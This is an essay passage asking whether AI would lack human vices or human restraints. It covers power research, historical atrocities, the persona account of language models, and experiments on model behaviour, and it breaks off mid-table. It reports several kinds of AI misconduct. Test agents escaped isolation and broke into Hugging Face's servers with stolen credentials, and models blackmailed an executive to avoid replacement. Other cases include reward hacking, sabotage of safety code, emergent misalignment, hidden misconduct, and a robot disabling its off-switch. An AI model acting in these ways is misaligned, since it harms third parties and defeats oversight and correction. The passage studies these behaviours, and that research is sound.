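In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners. He ended it after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards. The experiment therefore cannot show what power alone does to people.

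Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 students to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone else (33% compared with 12%). The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less likely to adopt another person's perspective. But when Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the test with about 3,000 people in 2016, they found almost no difference between the groups.

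Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008) had 118 students tell each other about painful experiences. Students who generally felt more powerful responded with less distress and compassion. However, the researchers did not assign anyone power, so the result could also mean that people who feel less compassion tend to feel more powerful. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Judith Hall and colleagues found that people with more power or status were, on average, slightly better at reading others.

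Games played for real money provide better evidence that power changes behaviour. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders increase their own earnings in ways that reduced the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders chose selfish options more often when they had more followers or more freedom to decide. In a second experiment with 240 people, selfish choices were most common among powerful leaders with high testosterone. This fits Zador and LeCun's suggestion, but the study was fairly small and measured the men's natural hormone levels rather than changing them. When Amos Nadler and colleagues (2019) gave 643 men either testosterone or a placebo, testosterone did not affect how well they read emotions from photographs of eyes.

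Bendahan's result also has a simpler explanation. Leaders with more followers can take more, so they gain more from being selfish even if power has not changed their character. An AI would have the same incentive if it wanted what the followers had.

### Taking what people need without hating them

Instrumental convergence is the main reply to Pinker and LeCun. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap. The builders want the site and give the ants' lives no weight, though they have nothing against the ants.

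The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar point in a public exchange with Zador and LeCun about their essay. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch it off, its best move is to press a button that disables the person. The robot has no survival instinct and would protect itself only so that it could fetch the coffee. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that no competent engineer would build a powerful machine without safeguards. By then they were disagreeing about how hard the safeguards would be to build, which has little to do with human drives.

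LeCun also cited orangutans as evidence that instrumental goals are weaker than built-in drives. Orangutans do show that an intelligent animal can live without dominating a group. But their wants are modest, and ruling other orangutans would help satisfy few of them.

Several researchers have tried to prove that artificial agents would tend to seek power. In a simple example, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, staying on is better in nine cases out of ten. However, training does not pick goals at random, and staying switched on is far less than taking over the world. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the published theorems do not establish that AI threatens humanity's survival.

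Pinker also rejects the fear of an indifferent AI, calling such scenarios self-refuting. He argues that they require people who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require an AI that is clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions.

The second half of this reply conflicts with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation, because an AI could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue a different goal. The first half depends on developers being careful, and Pinker has become less confident about that. In 2015 he expected AI to advance so slowly that engineers would have plenty of time to add safeguards. In September 2026 he published an open letter to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI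 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He still thinks the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a desire for dominance, but he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously.

The letter also repeated Pinker's view that intelligence is a set of particular skills rather than a single quantity that can grow without limit. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will eventually surpass people. That may answer Pinker's doubts about AI's capabilities, but it isn't evidence about what AI will want.

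Readers of Boudry's essay objected that AI agents already pursue goals for longer and longer periods. One pointed out that agents running on OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The agents could do this without malice or an animal's instinct for self-preservation. Even if Boudry's distinction between two kinds of goal is correct, the narrower kind can still do harm.

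### Malice and indifference in three atrocities

Someone acts from malice if they want the victim to suffer or die, and from indifference if they give the victim's welfare no weight and accept the harm as a means or a side effect. Many atrocities involve both, often in different people.

In Rwanda, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsi between April and July 1994. Their followers killed infants, who owned nothing and threatened nobody, and kept killing while their side was losing a civil war. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that most described pressure from other Hutu, or fear and anger about the war, more than long-standing hatred. Prisoners have reason to blame others, but Straus's findings suggest that many ordinary killers did not share the organisers' malice. An AI without hatred or a need to fit in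 would lack most of these motives, although it might still attack a group it considered a threat.

In 1781, the crew of the British slave ship *Zong* threw about 130 enslaved Africans into the sea, later saying that the ship was running out of water. The owners claimed £30 in insurance for each person killed, as lost cargo, but the policy would have paid nothing for people who died of disease. Malice seems to have played little part. The crew and owners only needed to value the Africans as goods to do this, and an AI that cared nothing for people could make the same calculation.

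King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, never went there. He wanted revenue, much of it from wild rubber. His agents held women hostage until the men of their villages had gathered enough rubber, and soldiers cut off the hands of the dead to prove that they had not wasted bullets. The hostage-taking served to extract work, and Leopold could profit from it without wishing the villagers any harm. His rule is therefore mainly a case of indifference at the top, although some of the men on the spot clearly enjoyed their cruelty.

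### How AI power could disempower people

Leopold's indifference was destructive partly because he needed the villagers' labour and could take it by force. An indifferent AI might not be in that position. Bales describes what else would have to be true for a powerful AI to disempower people.

Bales distinguishes power-to, the ability to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do things. Instrumental convergence predicts that AIs will seek power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer, and her patients can do more too. So AI gaining power doesn't by itself mean that people will lose it. Bales identifies three kinds of loss that could follow if further conditions hold.

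Domination means AI has illegitimate power over people. An AI might want such power to use people's labour or to stop them interfering. But it would have to be strong enough to control people and weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure it exists. Force would also have to work better than trade, as it did for Leopold.

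Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter. An AI could cause this by taking the resources people need, without controlling anyone. Bales thinks this is much more likely if an AI's goals are broad. A trading system that must make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more resources, while one that must advise on a single trade within the next minute has little use for them. He adds that a great many systems with modest goals might still strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field.

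Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. This could happen even if people lived well. For instance, they might keep the Earth while AIs settled the rest of the galaxy and decided what happened there.

Bales lists ten claims behind the case for radical disempowerment. Four are about goals: some AIs will pursue goals, some of these goals will be broad, people will not control them well enough, and seeking power will help achieve the goals. Three are about ability: these AIs will be more capable than people, they will outnumber people, and people will give them a lot of power. The last three claims are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force will work better than trade, and that AIs will gain power in ways that deprive others. Disempowerment could happen without all ten being true, and would not be certain even if they were. Bales considers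 the existing arguments for them speculative.

None of the ten items on the list mentions hatred or a desire to dominate, so showing that AIs lack these drives doesn't refute any of them. Boudry and Pinker raise stronger objections. Boudry doubts that AIs will have lasting goals, and Pinker doubts that people would give control to an untested machine.

### When the missing vices would outweigh the missing restraints

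The invented forty pairs of groups can show what the hopeful argument requires. The stronger side attacked in sixteen pairs and held back in 24. Suppose that *v* of the attacks would not have happened without malice or the love of domination, and that *p* of the cases of restraint depended on empathy and norms. An AI that had none of these motives, but was otherwise in the same position as the stronger groups, would attack in

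16 − *v* + *p*

pairs. It would be less violent than the humans only if *v* were larger than *p*. If *v* is 10 and *p* is 6, it attacks in 12 pairs. If *v* is 4 and *p* is 12, it attacks in 24.

This calculation assumes that the AI wants the same things as human rulers and faces the same dangers. If it wanted very little, it might attack hardly anyone. If it wanted everything the groups owned and nobody could punish it, the other 24 − *p* cases of restraint would disappear too, and it would attack in at least 40 − *v* pairs. Even if *v* were 10, it would attack in at least 30 of the 40 pairs.

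The number of attacks also doesn't measure how destructive each one is. Malice can drive people to hunt down survivors who no longer have anything worth taking. But a ruler who enjoys being obeyed has a reason to keep subjects alive, which an AI that wanted only their land would lack.

The historical value of *v* depends heavily on why people were greedy. If Cortés and Pizarro conquered mainly to outrank other Spaniards, their conquests count towards *v*, because an AI with no interest in rank would not have attempted them. But people have also seized land and labour because these were useful, as British settlers did in Australia and Leopold did in the Congo. An AI with broad goals could have the same reason to take them. AIs' lack of human vices would reduce the danger more than their lack of human restraints would increase it only if human violence came mostly from motives like hatred and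 rivalry, and if AIs either wanted little that people need or could get it more easily by trade.

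## Whether training on human text passes on human social motives

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have human motives. If they do, both the objection that AI lacks human restraints and the hope that it lacks human vices are wrong about language models.

### The case for transmission

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest recent account of how training on human text could pass on human social motives. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers, including Byrnes.

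Their account starts with pretraining. To predict how a story continues, a model has to work out what the people in it want. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A Claude model that had only been pretrained ended the passage with David putting his own ambition first and giving her a lukewarm reference. It could hardly have written that ending without some representation of what David wanted. By the end of pretraining, a model can portray a vast range of such characters, or personas, real and fictional.

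Marks and colleagues think that post-training, the later stages of training, mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant that users talk to. Each training example is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is, and makes the model more likely to portray that sort of person. Reusing a character is also easier than building a new source of goals. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

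The best evidence for this account comes from a strange side effect of training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the code contained nothing about either. Someone who secretly puts flaws in another person's program may well be malicious, and the models seem to have learned to behave like that kind of person in general. The same training did not have this effect when the user's request asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

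Miles Wang and colleagues looked inside OpenAI's GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Christina Lu and colleagues found that the internal feature distinguishing the Assistant from other characters existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human types. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find human concepts in models partly because those are the easiest to recognise.

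A character drawn from human writing is not necessarily kind. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They also warn that the model may portray the Assistant as wanting revenge if the Assistant believes people have mistreated it.

The character need not resemble a person, either. Researchers once started a Claude model's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. The model had picked up a human idea of how machines behave, since hardly any human wants to make paperclips but AIs in stories about AI takeover often do.

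Even if training passed on human social motives completely, that would not make AI safe. In the invented example of forty pairs, the stronger human group held back 60% of the time. An AI with an average mixture of human motives and the same kind of power might hold back about as often. History would then be a better guide to AI behavior, but we would still expect many conquests. To make conquest less likely, developers would have to select an unusually restrained character for the AI.

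### The case against

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about empathy also applies to other social feelings, such as grief and shame. A model without a humanlike brain could predict these feelings accurately without having anything like them.

The argument that culture made people kinder only by acting on human brains also counts against the idea that training on human text passes on social motives. A child and a parrot who grow up hearing the same apologies may both learn to say sorry, but only the child learns to feel sorry. A language model is far better than a parrot at judging when somebody ought to apologise, but it could have that knowledge without the feeling.

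Yudkowsky and Soares add in *If Anyone Builds It* that even people end up with very different values, which is a bad sign for an engineer who needs the same result every time. They think concern for all feeling creatures is much more likely to appear in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems.

Someone who accepts the persona account can grant much of this. An actor who plays a kind man may not be kind himself, but if he never leaves the part, he will treat people kindly. Language models also operate computers, so the character they portray affects what they do as well as what they say. The remaining dispute is whether anything besides the character influences the model's actions.

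Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has goals of its own. At one extreme, it has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask that it could take off. At the other, it is like an operating system running programs, and only the characters have goals.

One of their experiments counts against the purest form of the second view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The model was continuing the user's message, not speaking as the Assistant, and it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each result a probability of about 50% across fifty versions of the test.

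So post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences or learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network portrays. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two sides. Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. But a language model learns what honesty and harmlessness mean early in its training, so those concepts are available to shape its motives. He agrees that a model could understand them perfectly and not care about them.

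Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, also thinks pessimists count every case of bad behaviour as evidence and ignore the good cases. When models have schemed or resisted shutdown, their reasons have mostly been understandable, such as finishing a task. Still, he found some of the garbled reasoning from OpenAI's models creepy, and he thinks it plausible that their motives are quite strange. He argues separately that safe AI may not need human-like motives.

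### Byrnes's three cases

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes asks whether three kinds of system would have Approval Reward and gives a different answer for each. Approval Reward is his name for the human drive to win the approval of people one admires.

The first kind of AI learns mainly by imitating people, as language models do. Because people have Approval Reward, Byrnes expects AIs that imitate them to show some of the behaviour it produces, and he thinks today's models do. Optimists find this reassuring. Pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes neither side because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI.

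The second kind gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, and would lack Approval Reward unless its programmers put it into the reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens. Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this. Almost all published reward functions respond to what an agent does, but he thinks the human version also responds to what a person is thinking, which is how someone can feel proud of a good intention nobody else knows about. Even with the right reward function, an AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. A developer racing competitors might also decide not to bother adding Approval Reward.

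The third kind is the idealised utility maximiser, an agent in decision theory that ranks possible outcomes and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward doesn't even fit this framework. People often wish they had different desires. A student may want to like homework, for example, because the people she admires would think well of her for it. A utility maximiser judges its desires only by what they lead to. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting to, because losing that desire would make a cure less likely. No real system matches this ideal exactly, so this case matters most if very capable AIs come to resemble it.

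Byrnes worries about the second and third cases because he thinks great ability comes from searching for whatever achieves a goal. A system can instead imitate people or use rules that people wrote for it, as the chess computer Deep Blue did, but he doesn't think either method can take it far beyond existing human knowledge. AlphaZero learned superhuman Go by searching, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to reach that level without techniques that produce ruthless maximisers. Ruthlessness is harmless in a board game, but he fears that an AI able to found and run companies might need the same kind of training.

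His doubt about language models is strong but not absolute. In December 2025 he compared the idea of AGI based on them to a square circle, then added that he might be wrong. In a 2026 discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he explained that people, alone and together, keep learning in an open-ended way over long periods, and that language models have no equivalent. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, is another name for superintelligence.)

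Progress in 2026 has made this doubt harder to share. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* began when its host approached Byrnes, surprised at how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become while remaining friendly. Improvement at programming does not refute Byrnes, because his claim is about learning that continues for years without human help. But each improvement without the ruthlessness he fears is some evidence for the optimists, and it makes his first case more important.

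According to Marks and colleagues, developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025. If language models reach AGI through much more reinforcement learning, they may begin as imitators and end up closer to the second kind of system.

### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited character

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, the model's character from pretraining should largely survive. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for and against that premise. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

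More reinforcement learning could also add goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who rewards a model for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might portray Alice, who knows about the games but lies about it. Or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The second method deceives users just as well even though Bob is telling the truth, so making every character honest would not prevent it.

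Others share this concern. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* says that training on example answers makes polite characters more likely and rude ones less likely, but cautions against assuming that reinforcement learning does the same. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can easily select for human ideas such as helpfulness, but calls the persona theory an incomplete account of how AI behaves now and will behave in future. Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory becoming less accurate in 2025, though they did not measure this. They think it could become much less useful as post-training grows.

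In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted people's behavior less well after post-training. They collected the responses of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments and calculated the probability each model gave to what each person did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. Among the instruction-following versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, the effect grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

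This is weak evidence that social motives are eroding. The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, and a model that stops making common human reasoning errors will predict people less well without becoming less kind. We should also expect some loss if the persona account is right, since a model that has settled into one character should be worse at predicting thousands of different people. Binz and colleagues did not separate reinforcement learning from other kinds of post-training. They also found that further training on human responses improved a model's predictions in new experiments, so post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like.

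Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more human-like or less so, and *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) used it for both, in different models. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) adapts training with automatic checks so that models keep their ability to play characters, and its method scored best on a test that includes staying in character. A model that plays many characters well doesn't necessarily have good motives.

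In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. Further training on conversations made it behave well in ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. When the researchers told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable, it went on cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This resembles the result with insecure code. Reinforcement learning seems to have damaged the Assistant's character by rewarding it for acting like a cheat.

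Another approach is to teach a model good values earlier in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents in a model's pretraining text, with each comment assessing its document against a written list of values. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only near the end for others. All the models then had the same post-training.

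The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. Models trained on the comments from the start were less likely to favour the dangerous option, while those trained on them only at the end did no better than models trained without them. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in the smaller models and 19 in the larger ones, although even the larger models were small by current standards.

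Pretraining text can affect a model's choices even after post-training. But another language model wrote the comments, and models trained only on the ordinary text made worse choices. The experiment therefore supports adding good examples more than relying on what people have already written. Its post-training used sample conversations without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether values learned in pretraining would persist after reinforcement learning.

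### Knowledge, behaviour and motives

Suppose a retired teacher lets an AI manage her savings. The AI may know that stealing from her would be wrong, be able to explain why, and leave her money alone in practice. She still can't infer from this what it would do if it could take everything, had a use for the money and was sure that nobody would find out. To be safe in that situation, she needs it to have a motive for not stealing that holds even when it would gain by stealing.

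Knowledge of human norms is easier to pass on than good behaviour or social motives, because pretraining requires it. Models also behave well much of the time, though tests are needed to show how far this extends. It is much harder to establish that models have human social motives, because a model without them would be nearly as likely to behave well in ordinary situations.

Some invented numbers show how hard it is to tell from routine behaviour whether an AI truly cares about a norm or merely expects inspections. Suppose an AI that cares behaves well 99% of the time in routine work, and one that expects inspections does so 98% of the time. One good act then multiplies the odds that the AI cares by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, and a hundred independent good acts multiply them by about 2.8. Now suppose that when theft would benefit the AI and seems undetectable, the first behaves well 90% of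 the time and the second 30%. One good act in that situation multiplies the odds by 3, slightly more than all hundred routine ones. Such a situation is hard to create without the AI recognising it as a test.

An AI's knowledge of human social motives does not answer the objection from shared human nature, because it is possible to know a commitment and still break it, as the Spaniards in Mexico did with their treaties. Good behaviour is enough while people can catch and correct an AI that misbehaves, but it is then hard to tell how much of the AI's restraint depends on those checks. If AI became too powerful for people to punish, only motives that hold even when acting on them is against the AI's interests could replace the human ones. Such motives would have to survive further training and apply to people who had nothing to offer in return, though they would not have to involve feelings.

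Human writing contains characters with motives like these, including the Moriori elders who kept Nunuku's law even though keeping it might get them killed. A model can learn to portray such a person, and post-training might select that character. However, nobody in that writing has held the kind of power over everyone else that a superintelligence might have, so we can't use a human example to predict how the character would use that power.

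## How current AI systems treat people and third parties

The simplest tests of how AI systems treat people are games with money. In the dictator game, the model has complete power over what the other player receives.

### Giving and sharing in games

In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had two early versions of ChatGPT play economic games that tens of thousands of people had also played. The chatbots tended to be more generous than the typical person. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four later models with the human players from Mei's study and found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave away more than people did in the dictator game.

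The same models did not treat others consistently well across games. In a public-goods game, where contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off, DeepSeek gave more than people did and Qwen gave less. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the first player's offer, which leaves both with nothing. All the models except DeepSeek accepted smaller offers than people would, so they were easier to exploit and did less to enforce fairness.

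Generosity in these games is weak evidence of restraint. A person who gives away half the money goes home with less, while a model loses nothing by giving away imaginary dollars. People also give much less when the rules let them take money from the other player, an option the models in these studies didn't have.

The wording of a model's instructions also affects how it treats others. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that slight changes to a prompt can significantly alter a model's decisions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models between $5 and $15 to divide and found that inducing sadness made reasoning models give more, as it does people. The effect on other models was weaker and less consistent. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, telling the model that it is a "generous" or a "selfish" decision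 maker. Since a model's character, unlike a human player's, may come largely from its instructions, one result is weak evidence of how it would treat people in another role.

Models that reason at length before answering may be less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested models in three cooperation games and three punishment games. The reasoning models cooperated less and punished unfairness less. Of two OpenAI models in the public-goods game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials and the reasoning model o1 in only 20%. Nearly all the systems that now work on their own for hours reason this way. But o1 may have approached the game as a problem of maximising points, so the result does not show that it would treat a real person selfishly.

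### Leverage over a person

Some tests give a model the power to blackmail someone. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't show how often blackmail would occur in an ordinary office.

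Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity for patterns that might drive such choices. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back into it and recorded its activity. They found the pattern associated with each emotion by averaging the activity over its stories and subtracting the average for all the emotions. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared in a new situation, or add it to the model's activity while it ran, a technique called steering.

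The patterns respond to the meaning of a message as well as to emotional words. When a user described taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous. In eight test conversations, the "loving" pattern rose just before the model replied, whether the user had lost his job, complained about a useless answer or mentioned a fact about honey.

Steering also changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of 64 activities, and scored each activity on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, which would increase its chance of being chosen over an equally rated activity from 50% to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" pattern lowered the score by 303 points.

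Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs in tests like Lynch's. Steering the model by adding the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" also raised it, as if the model had lost some of its hesitation. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

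So emotion-like patterns can affect how a model treats someone in its power. But calm and nervousness are different from concern for the executive, and a calm person can be cruel. A model might leave him alone because its situation seems less urgent, without giving his interests any more weight.

### Are the patterns emotions?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers a different explanation of the patterns. People usually describe desperate situations in emotional language, so a pattern taken from stories about desperation might represent having few options left, rather than anything like a feeling. The model would then do whatever is typical of such a situation in its training text.

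Peiris points to Anthropic's published results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Adding positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and adding negative ones made it take fewer. But in other tests, the negative "desperate" pattern rose before the model cheated. Peiris considers the reply that different negative emotions should have different effects, since fear makes people careful while desperation makes them reckless, but thinks this makes the emotional explanation hard to test.

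The dispute affects how developers might keep a model safe. Peiris cites a 2026 study in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises and never chose to withdraw. If they escalated because crises in stories usually escalate, making them calmer might not help. Peiris proposes measuring the emotional patterns in episodes where Mythos Preview hid its misconduct. Anthropic's published analysis covers those episodes only with other tools. If the patterns were flat while the model hid its misconduct, monitoring them would miss some of its most dangerous behaviour.

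Other researchers have steered generosity more directly. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that strengthening an "altruism" pattern made a model share more in dictator and ultimatum games, while suppressing it had weaker and more variable effects. In *Social Priors* (2026), steering emotion-related patterns changed the amount a model transferred by at most $0.13, even when the steering was four times as large as the measured gap between the study's "Prosocial" and "Antisocial" models. Steering beyond that level had larger effects, but effects that appear only under such extreme steering may play little part in normal behaviour.

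*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found that empathy in models has several partly overlapping components, including reacting warmly and interpreting what someone feels. A developer could therefore make a model sound kinder without improving its understanding of people as much, or the reverse. Neither change would guarantee that the model would give up anything to help them.

### Favouring machines and favouring groups

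Models can also disadvantage people without threatening them. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models choose between two consumer products, two academic papers or two films. A person had described one option and a language model the other. The models consistently favoured the option with the machine-written description. Human raters had a weaker preference for machine-written text, so better writing probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

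This preference may come from a style the models share rather than from loyalty to other machines. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing over that of other models. The models were also not told who had written each text, so the preference need not involve any intent to favour machines.

In 2025, Jiannan Xu and colleagues simulated hiring for 24 occupations, using language models to screen applicants. Applicants who used the screening model to write their CVs were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. An employer who relied on such a system would harm applicants who wrote their own CVs, even though neither the employer nor the model bore them any ill will.

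Models can also learn people's habit of favouring their own group from the text they are trained on. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained, and some that had further training, wrote more positively about "we" and more negatively about "they". Choosing training text carefully and training the models further reduced the bias a good deal. Models could apply this habit to other groups, but the results do not show that they see themselves as a group opposed to humans, because the "we" in these sentences usually means some group of people.

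### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of bad training can undo much of a model's good behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), it then gave harmful answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, and the more capable GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody trained the models to give such answers.

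Training on risky financial advice can also misalign a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that such training raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%. Steering the damaged model towards honesty made it more honest than the original, but 21–24% of its answers were still misaligned. Honesty and concern for people therefore seem to be at least partly separate in such a model.

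*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists other causes, including bad medical advice and reinforcement learning that rewards cheating. It also describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models whose misalignment was hard to detect. After harmless further training, the models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples.

People who learn one bad habit, such as cutting corners at work, rarely change as much as Betley's models did, some of which said they hoped machines would enslave humanity. A model's kindness may therefore be less stable than that of the people whose writing it learned from. These results also weaken the hope that AI will lack human vices, because the damaged models expressed malice as well as indifference. However, most of the tests measured only short written answers, so they don't show whether the models would or could carry out a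 threat.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test. The main account of their reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking requests.

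Each agent had to complete a hacking exercise on a target that OpenAI had provided, and the instructions allowed only one method. The exercises' designers estimated that 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to complete that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and breaking into its servers. Most were looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the exercises.

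Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent that decided to continue gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." Some agents did show restraint. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the attack. A third vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to private data. Very few considered alerting a human, and none did.

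The agents treated each other very differently. They shared discoveries that would not help with their own exercises, and some risked failing so that others could learn from the attempt. This resembles the parochial altruism of human groups. However, a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so their cooperation may not have come from human writing. Hugging Face had something the agents thought would be useful, and there was no sign that they hated it.

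METR warns that its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. The main events are fairly certain, but the counts of the agents' motives are less so. An AI analysis of 100 agents found that 97 wanted information about the scoring and 21 wanted to help their peers, but METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

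### Pressure on a software maintainer

Later the same month, an agent targeted individual people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

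| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
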